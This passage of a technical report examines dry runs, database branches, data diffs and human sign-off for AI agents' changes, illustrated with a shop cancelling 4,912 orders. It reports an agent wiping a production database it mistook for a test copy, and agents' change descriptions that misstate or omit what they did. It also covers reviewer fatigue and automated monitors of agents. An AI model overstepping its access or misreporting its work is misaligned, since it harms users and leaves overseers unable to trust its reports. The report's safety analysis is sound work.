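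A dry-run request cannot build on an earlier one. If a script creates an object and then updates it, the dry run of the update fails with a "not found" error because the dry run of the creation did not store the object.

### Executing the script and rolling it back

Databases offer something better for a job like the shop's. Nobody else can see the changes that a script makes inside a transaction until the script commits them. If it rolls back instead, the database discards them. The shop can therefore execute the real command, look at the result and undo it:

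```
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE order_date < CURRENT_DATE - 30
  AND payment_date IS NULL
  AND status <> 'cancelled';
SELECT count(*) FROM email_queue
WHERE created_at = now();
ROLLBACK;
```

PostgreSQL returns `UPDATE 4912`. The trigger really fires and adds its emails to the queue, which in this shop is a table in the same database. The trigger stamps each email with `now()`, which in PostgreSQL is the time the transaction began, so the second query counts only the emails from this rehearsal and returns 4,912. The rollback restores the orders' old statuses and removes the new emails from the queue. The program that sends the shop's email never saw them.

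The rehearsal reveals an effect that doesn't appear in the script, but only because somebody thought to query the email queue. An agent that doesn't know about the trigger has no reason to look there. A more reliable rehearsal would compare every table before and after, or at least every table that the transaction changed.

Now suppose that the script sends the emails itself:

```
for order in overdue:
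    cancel(order)
    send_email(order.customer, "Your order is cancelled")
db.rollback()
```

The rollback restores the orders, but 4,912 emails have already been sent. Most are cancellation notices to customers who paid long ago, and staff who look up those orders see nothing wrong. A rollback undoes only changes to the database, so it can't reverse refunds, text messages or any other call to an outside service either.

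Even there, a rollback doesn't undo everything. PostgreSQL numbers new rows from a counter called a sequence, and numbers used in a rolled-back transaction aren't reused, because other transactions would have to wait until it was clear which numbers were free. If the email queue uses a sequence, the rehearsal uses up 4,912 numbers. The gap is usually harmless, but it could matter to a business that has to number its invoices consecutively.

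The rehearsal can also delay customers. PostgreSQL locks each updated row until the transaction ends. People can still view those orders, but a payment that updates one of them has to wait. Some commands, including TRUNCATE, lock the whole table and block readers too. If the manager went to lunch with the transaction open, the rehearsal would cause a small outage. It is better to save the results, roll back immediately and then ask for approval, although *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system that holds the transaction open, checks its effects and then commits it.

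Some effects appear only at or after commit. Developers can set certain PostgreSQL triggers and checks to run at commit, and a dry run that never commits will miss them unless it forces them to run early. Other systems may also copy committed changes out of the database and act on them. A dry run won't show, for example, that warehouse software collects newly cancelled orders every night and sends staff instructions to unpack them.

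A script that contains its own COMMIT is more dangerous because the database saves the changes at that point, and the ROLLBACK at the end can't undo them. In MySQL, many commands that alter a table's structure also commit the open transaction automatically. Whoever runs the rehearsal has to check for these commands beforehand or use a copy of the data.

PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command can cause a similar accident. By default, it shows the database's plan for carrying out a command and the estimated number of rows, without running the command. With the ANALYZE option, EXPLAIN also runs the command. Crunchy Data's *sql explain*, a hosted copy of the manual page, therefore recommends putting EXPLAIN ANALYZE between BEGIN and ROLLBACK for commands that change data.

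In 2020, PostgreSQL's developers discussed letting users change EXPLAIN's defaults through a general setting. In *Re: Explain Analyze (Rollback off) Suggestion*, Tom Lane opposed any setting that controlled whether EXPLAIN actually ran the query, because somebody would forget it was on and destroy data. He didn't think an automatic rollback would prevent all the damage, since "Not all side-effects of a query can be rolled back."

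### Running on a copy or branch

The remaining option is to run the script on other data. The shop could restore last night's backup to a separate server, run the whole script there and see what changed. The script can commit any number of times, later steps can use the results of earlier ones, and no customer has to wait for a lock. The agent doesn't need access to production for this.

Copying a large database takes time and storage, so some database systems offer branches. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated version of a database that can change independently of its parent while sharing as much unchanged data with it as possible. A new branch points to the parent's data, and the system stores new data only for the parts that change, a technique called copy-on-write. A branch of the shop's database could therefore contain every order while using little extra space.

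*Zeta-Lite* (2026), which describes a small database that runs inside a web browser, gives the usual sequence. An agent creates a branch, works there and inspects the result. It can then merge the branch into the main version, including any changes to table structure, or drop it and lose nothing. If the main version has changed in the meantime, the agent can rebase the branch, which updates its starting point.

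Agents already use branches heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a company that offers a branchable version of PostgreSQL, agents created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) found that many systems took seconds or minutes to create a branch, and none could efficiently run queries across several branches. These limits are serious for an agent trying hundreds of variations, but hardly matter to a shop that needs one rehearsal before cancelling thousands of orders.

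Merging is harder for a live business. *BranchBench* tests branches with no other users on the database. The shop's customers keep placing and paying for orders while the manager reads the results, so the shop would probably drop the branch and run the script again on production.

A script run on a copy can also still affect outside systems. If the copied settings include the address and password of the shop's mail service, a script that sends emails directly will send real ones from the copy. Whoever sets up the copy has to replace every such connection.

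The people rehearsing the script can block its outside calls, but then it may stop at the first one. They can instead use a substitute that records each request and returns a plausible answer, which would let the shop see 4,912 attempted emails without sending any. This works well for emails, since the script rarely needs more than an acknowledgement. For refunds, the result depends on how the substitute answers. A real payment provider would refuse some refunds because a card had expired or the money had already been returned, and the script might handle those refusals badly. If the substitute accepts every refund, the rehearsal won't test how the script handles them. Many payment providers offer a test mode, but its customers and cards are invented.

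The second premise therefore holds up well for changes inside a database, as long as the rehearsal runs the real script on real data and something checks all the tables. The shop could find all 4,912 cancellations and all 4,912 queued emails this way. The premise holds up less well for effects outside the database, because the rehearsal can usually show the requests the script would send to another system, but not how that system would respond.

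### Naming the target

All of this assumes that the dry run happens in the environment people think it does. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook production for a test environment and damaged it with a command meant for comparisons.

Antipov recounts the case from the developer's Reddit post. The developer was reworking pages of a personal web project and had connected the agent directly to the live database, with permission to run commands and fix problems by itself. The project used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of a database. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of that structure.

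To make such a comparison, Prisma can use a "shadow database", a disposable database that it empties and then rebuilds by replaying the project's past changes. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated folder of changes.

The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost its user records and reviews, nearly 130 entries about software tools, and the settings for 21 comparison pages. Two tables disappeared because the outdated folder didn't mention them. The developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild parts of the site and refill the database.

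A reviewer might well have approved a command with "diff" in its name without looking closely. The danger was in the database address, which is typically a long string of characters that looks much like any other database's address. A preview should therefore start with its target in words the reviewer will recognise, such as "production orders database". If the command uses more than one database, the preview should list each one with what will happen to it. In this case, the line "Shadow database: production, will be erased" would have been hard to miss.

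The label has to come from a source other than the agent, because an agent that has confused two databases will write the wrong name. The harness can look up the address in a list that people maintain, or query the database for something that distinguishes it. For example, a database whose newest order is two minutes old probably isn't the test copy. The harness has to make these checks before the dry run as well as before the real run, since in this case the comparison itself did the damage.

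## Diffs: showing effects instead of commands

A dry run can find all 4,912 cancellations and still not help the manager, who might get only the script to approve, or a list of 4,912 rows and ten minutes to read it. The third premise, that a reviewer who sees the effects will notice a wrong one, can hold only if the reviewer sees them in a form that a person can take in.

### Code, configuration and data

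Software developers use the word "diff" for lists of quite different things. A code diff lists the lines that changed in a program. Suppose the agent edits last month's cancellation script so that it cancels orders after 3 days instead of 30:

```
-WHERE order_date < CURRENT_DATE - 30
+WHERE order_date < CURRENT_DATE - 3
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. The whole change is one missing zero.

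A configuration diff lists changes to the settings and structures that programs rely on. A Terraform plan is a configuration diff for servers and databases. DoltHub's Dolt, a database with built-in version control, offers a "schema diff" that compares the commands defining a table before and after a change. The schema diff looks the same however many rows the table holds.

A data diff, the kind that the shop's manager needs, lists the stored values that changed.

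The number of rows a script changes depends on what the database contains at the time, so approving the code diff does not amount to approving the data diff. With the missing zero, the script might cancel two extra orders in a quiet week and thousands after a sale. If it runs again next month without any edits, it will produce an entirely new data diff even though the code diff is empty. A reviewer could confirm that the shop's original command is correct SQL and still not know that 4,600 of the matching orders belong to customers who have paid by invoice.

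Reading the code before the rehearsal is still worthwhile because it can reveal, for instance, that a script sends emails directly.

### What permission prompts show

Most agents ask users to approve a command, which is even less informative than a code diff. In 31 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, an approval prompt showed the user a command but not its effects. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

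Long commands can also obscure their effects. In one example, the user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in a single file. The approval prompt showed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, replaced the word, and then searched the file for both the old and the new word. The effect was one changed word. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part of the chain that edits the file. Choosing it would have let Codex edit any other file the same way without asking.

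Better displays exist, but mostly for other kinds of approval. In their survey of 21 agent systems, Wang and colleagues found displays ranging from a bare "Allow this action?" to full diffs and written plans. Claude Code shows a diff when the agent edits a file with its built-in tool, and Devin, another coding agent, has the user review a plan and later the finished code. The most common prompts, however, cover a single command and show only its text. A Claude Code user may therefore see a full diff for a spelling correction but only the command text when the agent wants to empty a table.

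Those diffs also compare files, so if the agent saves its cancellation script before running it, the user again sees a code diff showing the lines of the script.

*The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) describes a prototype chat program whose assistant can propose changes to the program's own settings, such as the model that a conversation uses. A card shows the effect by naming the conversation and giving the old and new values where they are available. Nothing changes until the user accepts. For a bulk change, the card lists every setting affected. Showing this is fairly easy when a program supports a short list of actions with known effects. For an arbitrary script, a tool has to run the script and compare the data before and after.

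### Producing a data diff

To compare two versions of a table, a program has to match each old row to the corresponding new one. Most tables have a primary key for this, a column or set of columns that uniquely identifies each row, such as the order number. With a primary key, Dolt shows a changed status as an update to that order. Without one, it shows a deleted row and an added row, so the shop's manager would have to match 4,912 deletions to 4,912 additions.

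*Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a data diff by counting rows. Each row in the old version counts as −1 and each row in the new version counts as +1, and the program adds up the counts of identical rows. The diff consists of the rows whose counts don't add up to zero. An unchanged order appears once in each version, so its counts cancel out. Order 20418 leaves two rows in the diff, one marked −1 with the status "delivered" and one marked +1 with the status "cancelled".

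An ordinary SQL query can do this for any two copies of a table, but it has to read both in full. On a 100-gigabyte test table with a primary key, the query took five to seven minutes. Gou and colleagues built a version that reads only the data written since the two copies diverged. It took 0.19 seconds when 1,000 rows had changed and 3.27 seconds when a million had. Large diffs can therefore be computed quickly if the database supports it. Neon, Snowflake and Supabase all let users create branches or writable copies, but according to Gou and colleagues, none of them can list the rows that differ between two branches.

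The shop has a simpler option, because PostgreSQL can return the old and new values of each row as it makes a change. The manual's example raises some prices by 10 percent and lists each product's old price, new price and the difference. In the rehearsal, the shop could add one line to the end of its UPDATE command:

```
RETURNING id, old.status AS old_status, new.status AS new_status
```

This lists all 4,912 orders before the rollback. If a trigger changes the order itself as the database writes it, PostgreSQL includes the change in the new values. But the list covers only the orders table, so the queued emails need a separate query.

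Effects outside the database have no rows to compare. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) handles these with an "effect outbox", which holds an agent's outward actions until the system has validated them. If the shop had one, the diff should show the waiting emails, with their recipients and text, alongside the orders.

### Making 4,912 changes readable

Printed at 50 lines to a page, the shop's full diff would run to 98 pages for the orders alone. The manager should be able to open it, but needs something shorter to start with. An invented preview might look like this:

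```
TARGET: production orders database

CHANGES
  orders         4,912 updated
  email_queue    4,912 added

ORDERS BY OLD STATUS AND PAYMENT METHOD
  awaiting payment, card       312  -> cancelled
  delivered, invoice         4,600  -> cancelled

LIMITS
  at most 500 cancellations              FAILED (4,912)
  no payment recorded in any table       FAILED (4,600)

LARGEST ORDER
  18207   $61,400   City Hospital   delivered -> cancelled

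RANDOM SAMPLE: 20 of 4,912 orders (open)
```

A useful diff starts with the number of rows inserted, updated and deleted in each table. DoltHub recommends a similar summary as a first check, because an import that was expected only to add rows needs a closer look if the summary includes modified ones. Counting by table also reveals effects that don't appear in the command, such as orders that the database deletes along with a customer.

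The groups come next, and in the shop's case they reveal the mistake, because no sensible rule for unpaid orders would cancel 4,600 that the shop has already delivered. This only works if the preview groups the orders by a relevant attribute. If it grouped them by country, the same cancellations might look ordinary. Staff who know the data should choose the grouping attributes for each important table in advance, because an agent that has misunderstood invoices has no reason to group by payment method.

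A program can also look for groups itself. *ChARLES* (He, Meliou and Fariha, 2024) argues that exhaustive lists of changes overwhelm people, and presents a tool that describes the changes as a few rules instead. The tool tries different ways of dividing the rows, fits a formula to each group, and scores the result as a weighted average of accuracy and simplicity, with equal weights by default.

The ChARLES paper's example has nine employees, seven of whom got a bigger bonus than the year before. An accurate summary needs several rules, such as a 5 percent increase plus $1,000 for everyone with a PhD. "Everyone receives about 6% increase" is much easier to read but wrong about the two employees whose bonuses stayed the same. An analyst looking for trends might accept that error, but it is dangerous in an approval, where the exceptions may be the mistakes. A preview that uses rules should therefore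 also list every row that doesn't fit them. ChARLES handles only changes to numbers, so a count per group works better for the shop's statuses.

Diffs of tables with many columns also need trimming. DoltHub's *Focused Diffs* (2025) introduced an option that shows only the primary key, the columns that changed and some details about the versions. In the shop's case, this would remove the clutter, but it would also hide the payment method, which the manager needs to see even though it didn't change. The preview should keep a few such columns for context.

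Limits are rules that the whole change must satisfy, and a program can check them against every row. Microsoft Entra Connect, which copies user accounts from an organisation's own directory to Microsoft's cloud service, has a simple limit that is on by default. If a synchronisation would delete more than 500 objects, Entra Connect stops before deleting any and emails a warning. Microsoft says this protects against accidents such as a filter change that leaves out a whole department.

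A limit on the number of changes would have stopped the shop's script, but it wouldn't stop a script that cancelled 312 wrong orders. The rule that no cancelled order may have a payment recorded in any table is more useful, since it catches even a single wrong cancellation. Somebody who knows about the invoice payments has to write that rule, but only once, and it then applies to every later script, whichever agent writes it. The agent shouldn't be able to change a limit, or it might finish the job by raising the limit from 500 to 5,000.

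The extreme cases, such as the largest order, the oldest one and the biggest change in value, come after the limits. A manager may not react to the number 4,912 but will probably remember delivering $61,400 worth of goods to a hospital. Extremes also help reveal errors of scale, such as a price that drops from $49 to 49 cents. Datafold's *Diff Results*, the documentation for a commercial table-comparison tool, describes a related display that plots the distribution of values in each column. It appears below a general overview and samples of rows that are missing from one table.

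### What a random sample can catch

The preview ends with a random sample because a sample is good at finding common errors and very bad at finding rare ones. About 94 percent of the shop's cancellations are wrong, so a random sample of just two has a 99.6 percent chance of including at least one wrong cancellation (1 − (312/4,912)²). Almost any sample would reveal the problem if each entry included enough detail for the manager to recognise it.

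Suppose the agent has fixed the condition for invoices, and only 5 cancellations in another batch of 4,912 are wrong, perhaps because those customers have agreed to pay in instalments. The chance that a random sample of 20 includes at least one of the five is about 20 × 5/4,912, or 2 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the manager would have to read about 2,200 entries.

A sample with no errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 14 percent of the cancellations (about 690 orders) were wrong, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about one time in 20.

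The other parts of the preview can reveal the five orders with instalment agreements if the shop records those agreements in a column. Grouping by that column would produce a line with a count of 5, and a limit that forbids cancelling orders with an active agreement would catch them without anyone reading the preview. If the agreements exist only in a salesperson's emails, no preview of the database will show them, and the shop has to rely on the reviewer knowing these customers.

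A program should draw the sample at random, since the first 20 rows of a list are often the oldest or otherwise unusual. It also helps to take a few rows from each group, so that the sample doesn't miss small groups.

### Why the agent shouldn't write the diff

Asking the agent what its script will change would be easier, and for code, such descriptions are usually fair. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review with a written description, from five coding agents. The researchers scored each description with a formula that checked, for example, whether it mentioned tests when no test file had changed. They found that 406 descriptions, or 1.7 percent, were badly mismatched with the code, with rates from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent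 for GitHub Copilot.

The formula was crude. In a sample of 600 that two of the researchers labelled by hand, it found only 55 percent of the bad mismatches, and about a quarter of the cases it flagged were false positives. Still, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally matched their code changes.

When a reviewer relies on an agent's description to approve a change, the kind of mismatch matters more than the overall rate. Gong and colleagues sorted 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong. In 45.4 percent, the main problem was that the description claimed changes the agent had not made, and in 22.0 percent the description left out significant changes. Omissions are more dangerous because reviewers can't object to changes they don't know about.

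An agent describing its own code has that code in its input, but it may have no information about the shop's trigger or the table of invoice payments. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, models predicted changes to data poorly even when they had all the information they needed. So the diff should come from a program that the agent can't edit and that compares the data before and after the rehearsal.

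The agent's description of what it was trying to do is still worth showing next to the diff. If the description is "cancel orders that nobody has paid for" and the diff includes 4,600 orders with payments, the manager can see the contradiction.

The diff also needs the old values. With only the new ones, all 4,912 entries would read "cancelled", which is what the manager asked for. An old value of "delivered" makes 4,600 of them look wrong. Similarly, a new price of $90 might be a modest discount from $100 or a disastrous one from $900.

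### Identifying what will change

Each entry in a diff has to identify the thing it changes, and some ways of identifying it are much safer than others. The best evidence comes from edits to code files. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) took 640 edits to 224 Python files and established the correct result of each in advance. He then wrote the edits in several formats, changed the files slightly, and applied the edits to see where they landed.

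One format used line numbers, as in "replace lines 40 to 52". If somebody adds a line near the top of the file, the intended text moves down and the edit overwrites the wrong lines. After a one-line shift, these edits corrupted 99.1 percent of the files without raising an error. Edits that named a function to replace went wrong 12.7 percent of the time even in files that hadn't changed, because some files contained several functions with the same name.

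Another format quoted the existing text and gave its replacement. When the program required an exact match, it never put an edit in the wrong place. If it couldn't find the text, it rejected the edit and reported an error, so an agent could read the file again and retry. Across all the disturbances, which included changed indentation, exact matching applied only 17.6 percent of the edits. Accepting near matches raised that to 97.7 percent, but the other 2.3 percent silently went to the wrong place, and this rate rose to 39 percent for edits with several parts.

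Exact matching was this safe only because the program also rejected edits when the quoted text appeared more than once. When Althoubi made the program use the first match instead, 2 percent of the edits went to the wrong place.

The benchmark tested code files with artificial disturbances, so its figures don't measure error rates in databases, but the same weakness can occur there. For example, an agent could cancel the wrong orders if it exports them to a spreadsheet, decides to cancel rows 2 to 313, and applies that decision by position after somebody has sorted the sheet. An entry that gives the order number and the expected old status is much closer to the exact-match format, because a program can find the order wherever it has moved and refuse the change if the status is different. Exact matching doesn't help if the change itself is a mistake, such as an entry that names the wrong order.

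### YoloFS: reviewing effects on files

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, is a test of how much it helps to show effects instead of commands. All of the agent's shell commands run inside YoloFS, so it can record every file change, whichever program makes the change. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files the command created, changed, renamed or deleted, and can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the net result, which leaves out any temporary files the agent created and then deleted.

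The researchers set up 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. In one, the agent had to run a code formatter that also deleted documentation. The harmful step was in a readable script in some tasks and in a compiled program without source code in others. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten of the eleven tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in eight, although the researchers had not told it to look for any. In one of these eight tasks, it ran a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes, and the list of effects included two deleted files. The agent reasoned that this was unusual for a linter and restored the files.

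In the remaining three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to be part of the task. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for normal behaviour. In the other two, a command overwrote settings files and the agent judged the new contents reasonable. YoloFS still held back all of these changes, so a user could have rejected them. But the experiment used an automated program in place of a user, so it did not test whether a person would have noticed the damage.

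The shop's mistake is more like these three than the other eight. An agent that has to cancel overdue orders would expect to see a list of cancelled orders, and would notice nothing strange unless it knew how the shop records invoice payments. Showing effects to the agent is an easy way to catch damage unrelated to the task. Catching the right kind of change to the wrong rows requires a person with knowledge the agent lacks, or a rule based on that knowledge.

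The results come from projects of 10 to 41 lines of code, where two missing files are easy to spot. YoloFS also covers only files, so it would not hold back an email or a command sent to the shop's database server.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether YoloFS interfered with 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. The agent completed 99 percent of them with YoloFS and 98 percent without it. With YoloFS, it interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9, mainly because it could make changes inside the project without first asking permission. These figures don't include the review at the end of the session, when the user has to read everything the agent changed.

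## Human sign-off: how often reviewers catch a bad change

The shop's manager now has a preview showing that the run would mark 4,600 delivered orders as cancelled. The third premise is that the manager will notice this and stop the run. In 2026 several research teams measured how often people stop an agent's bad actions, but most of the people they studied had far less information than this preview provides.

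### Prompts, plans and diffs

The mistakes a person can catch depend on what they are shown. A permission prompt would show the shop's manager the UPDATE command, or perhaps only the name of the file that contains it.

Other approvals come before the work starts. The agent describes its plan, such as "cancel orders older than 30 days with no payment date", and the manager accepts or changes it. Somebody who knows about the invoices has a fair chance of objecting at this point, but the number of orders affected appears only in the diff that the manager signs off on.

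According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 3 percent of permission prompts and 39 percent of plans. These rates don't measure how often users catch a bad change, or how much more carefully they check plans than prompts. People reject plans because they would rather do the job another way or have thought of something to add, and most permission prompts are for harmless commands that deserve approval. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject 0.1 percent of them. Users who reject 3 percent could be rejecting 30 times as many prompts as they need to and still be missing the dangerous one.

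To find out how many bad commands people catch, somebody has to know which commands are bad. The simplest way is to plant them.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt would not run the dangerous command.

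Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent).

The testers blocked about 17 percent of the planted dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares testers who saw it early with others who saw it late.

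The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the automated reviewer. They blocked only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so the two together would have caught 943 of 1,053, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked (137 of 937) but only 5 percent of those it allowed (6 of 116), where a second check was most needed.

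Permission prompts did very badly in this test, but the result is much weaker evidence about sign-off on a diff. The testers were not protecting their own systems and had no customers to answer to. They saw the text of a command, with no list of its effects, in a long series of routine requests. The company that ran the comparison also makes auto mode and was explaining why it decided to turn that mode on by default.

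The testers should have found the job easier, though, because they were professionals under evaluation and the commands were clearly dangerous. The shop's UPDATE command looks harmless, so people who saw only its text might well do worse than 13.6 percent.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode.

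Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions for review, so they are not typical. If those systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with real harm will be lower in that mode even if auto mode prevents no harm. Users also chose their own mode, and they may keep manual approval on for the work that can do the most damage. The comparison is consistent with the experiment's results but would not be convincing on its own.

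### Approval fatigue

People who see the same kind of approval prompt again and again stop reading it. This is called approval fatigue, and many users of coding agents deal with it by turning the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code users had bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, almost half of its command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. In the damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, some users had turned prompts off because they would otherwise have faced hundreds in a session.

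Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. Suppose a program scores the risk of each of an agent's actions, sends those above a threshold to a person, and lets the rest run. If the threshold is lowered, fewer dangerous actions run without review, but the person has more actions to review, gets more tired, and approves a larger share of the dangerous ones.

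Turan models the person's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, with this formula:

```
reliability = max(0.2, 1 - 0.02 × max(0, n - C))
```

n is the number of reviews so far, and C is the number the person can do before getting tired. If C is 25, the person catches everything in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 percent at the 65th, where it stays.

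Turan applied the model to 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be hard to judge, and used a language model to score the unclear ones. The table compares sending every action to the human reviewer with sending whichever share let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Dangerous actions that got through when the person reviewed everything | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share |
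|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 64% | 56% |
| 25 | 57% | 64% | 42% |
| 50 | 39% | 72% | 22% |

No people took part in the study. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows directly from the assumption about fatigue, and nobody has fitted the curve to data from real reviewers. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every bad change.

Anthropic's experiment partly supports this, since the testers did get worse during a session. But even early on, they caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands. Fatigue can't explain those early misses, so asking for approval less often would not have been enough. More likely, the prompts showed too little information, or the testers had no reason to care about the system.

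An experiment in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives another reason for doubt. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

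One group had to decide on all 18 actions, including 7 unrequested ones. For a second group, a model let 8 actions through, and people decided on the other 10, which included all 7 unrequested ones. The second group approved 46.1 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3 percent in the first group, so fewer prompts did not appear to make people more careful.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions until the action came up. They then approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

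Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Some participants may also have approved actions nobody asked for because they welcomed the extra help, not because they missed a mistake. For example, 88 percent of those who decided on every action approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Still, the experiment gives no sign that cutting the number of prompts is enough to make people stricter.

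People who review diffs may also become less strict over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed reviewers of pull requests written by coding agents. The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first tenth of a reviewer's experience and the last, although the pull requests did not get smaller. The reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything, because their approval rate for pull requests written by humans fell over the same period. They may have stopped reading the agents' changes closely, or they may have learned which jobs an agent does well, and we can't tell which from the approval rate.

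### How developers say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7 percent said they read the requests carefully, 33.6 percent skim them, and 20.6 percent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some work and said, "I'm not going to read anything."

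About 77 percent of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete data or to gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. Two-thirds said they are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task.

These sensible habits would help with an agent like the one that asked an interviewee for permission to delete the whole C drive. They would help the shop less, because its command fits the task well, though it might get a second look for writing to the database.

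Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review agents' actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents were also more likely than those who weren't to approve actions without close review (70 percent, compared with 43 percent), and this difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

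Developers who inspected diffs of their agents' code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to database and production settings without checking them carefully. Reading diffs may make developers think about what a change will do, or cautious developers may be careful about both.

Both surveys rely on self-reports, and approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can be reasonable. The surveys help explain how bad commands get through, but they don't measure how many do.

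### Showing reviewers the consequences

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of whether people do better when they see consequences. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so the request is wrong only because the agent had already put the raw rows in the file.

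In these scenarios the agent goes wrong because an attacker has planted instructions in something it reads. The reviewer would see much the same request if the agent had made a mistake on its own.

The researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests involving email, documents or purchasing, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
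|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action and its inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The reviewer learns from the statement of the consequence, for instance, that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The reviewer still has to check the user's instructions to see that this is forbidden.

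People who saw a statement of the consequence caught about 76 percent of the bad requests, compared with 45 percent for those who saw only a short description. Most of the improvement came from having more information. The effect of the last step, which only reorganised the facts, is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced bad approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range was from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a problem depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with or without the statement.

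These volunteers did far better than Anthropic's testers, but half of the requests they reviewed were bad, so they had good reason to look for problems. A manager who has approved 50 correct diffs in a row would probably be less alert. The volunteers also rejected more good requests as they got more information, which would cause more delays in a business.

A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned interface for checking an agent's finished work. People using it found errors faster than people using the ordinary interface, but were hardly better at telling correct results from incorrect ones (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). They were also considerably more confident when they accepted a wrong result.

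No study appears to have measured how often people catch a wrong change in a data diff, so the 80 percent in the earlier calculation remains a made-up figure. In November 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues listed the benefit of previewing an action's effects as a hypothesis for others to test. The shop's manager can reasonably be expected to do better than the people in these experiments, because the manager knows the customers and the preview shows the 4,600 delivered orders on a separate line. But that is an argument from the design of the preview, not a measured result.

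### How accurate automated reviewers are

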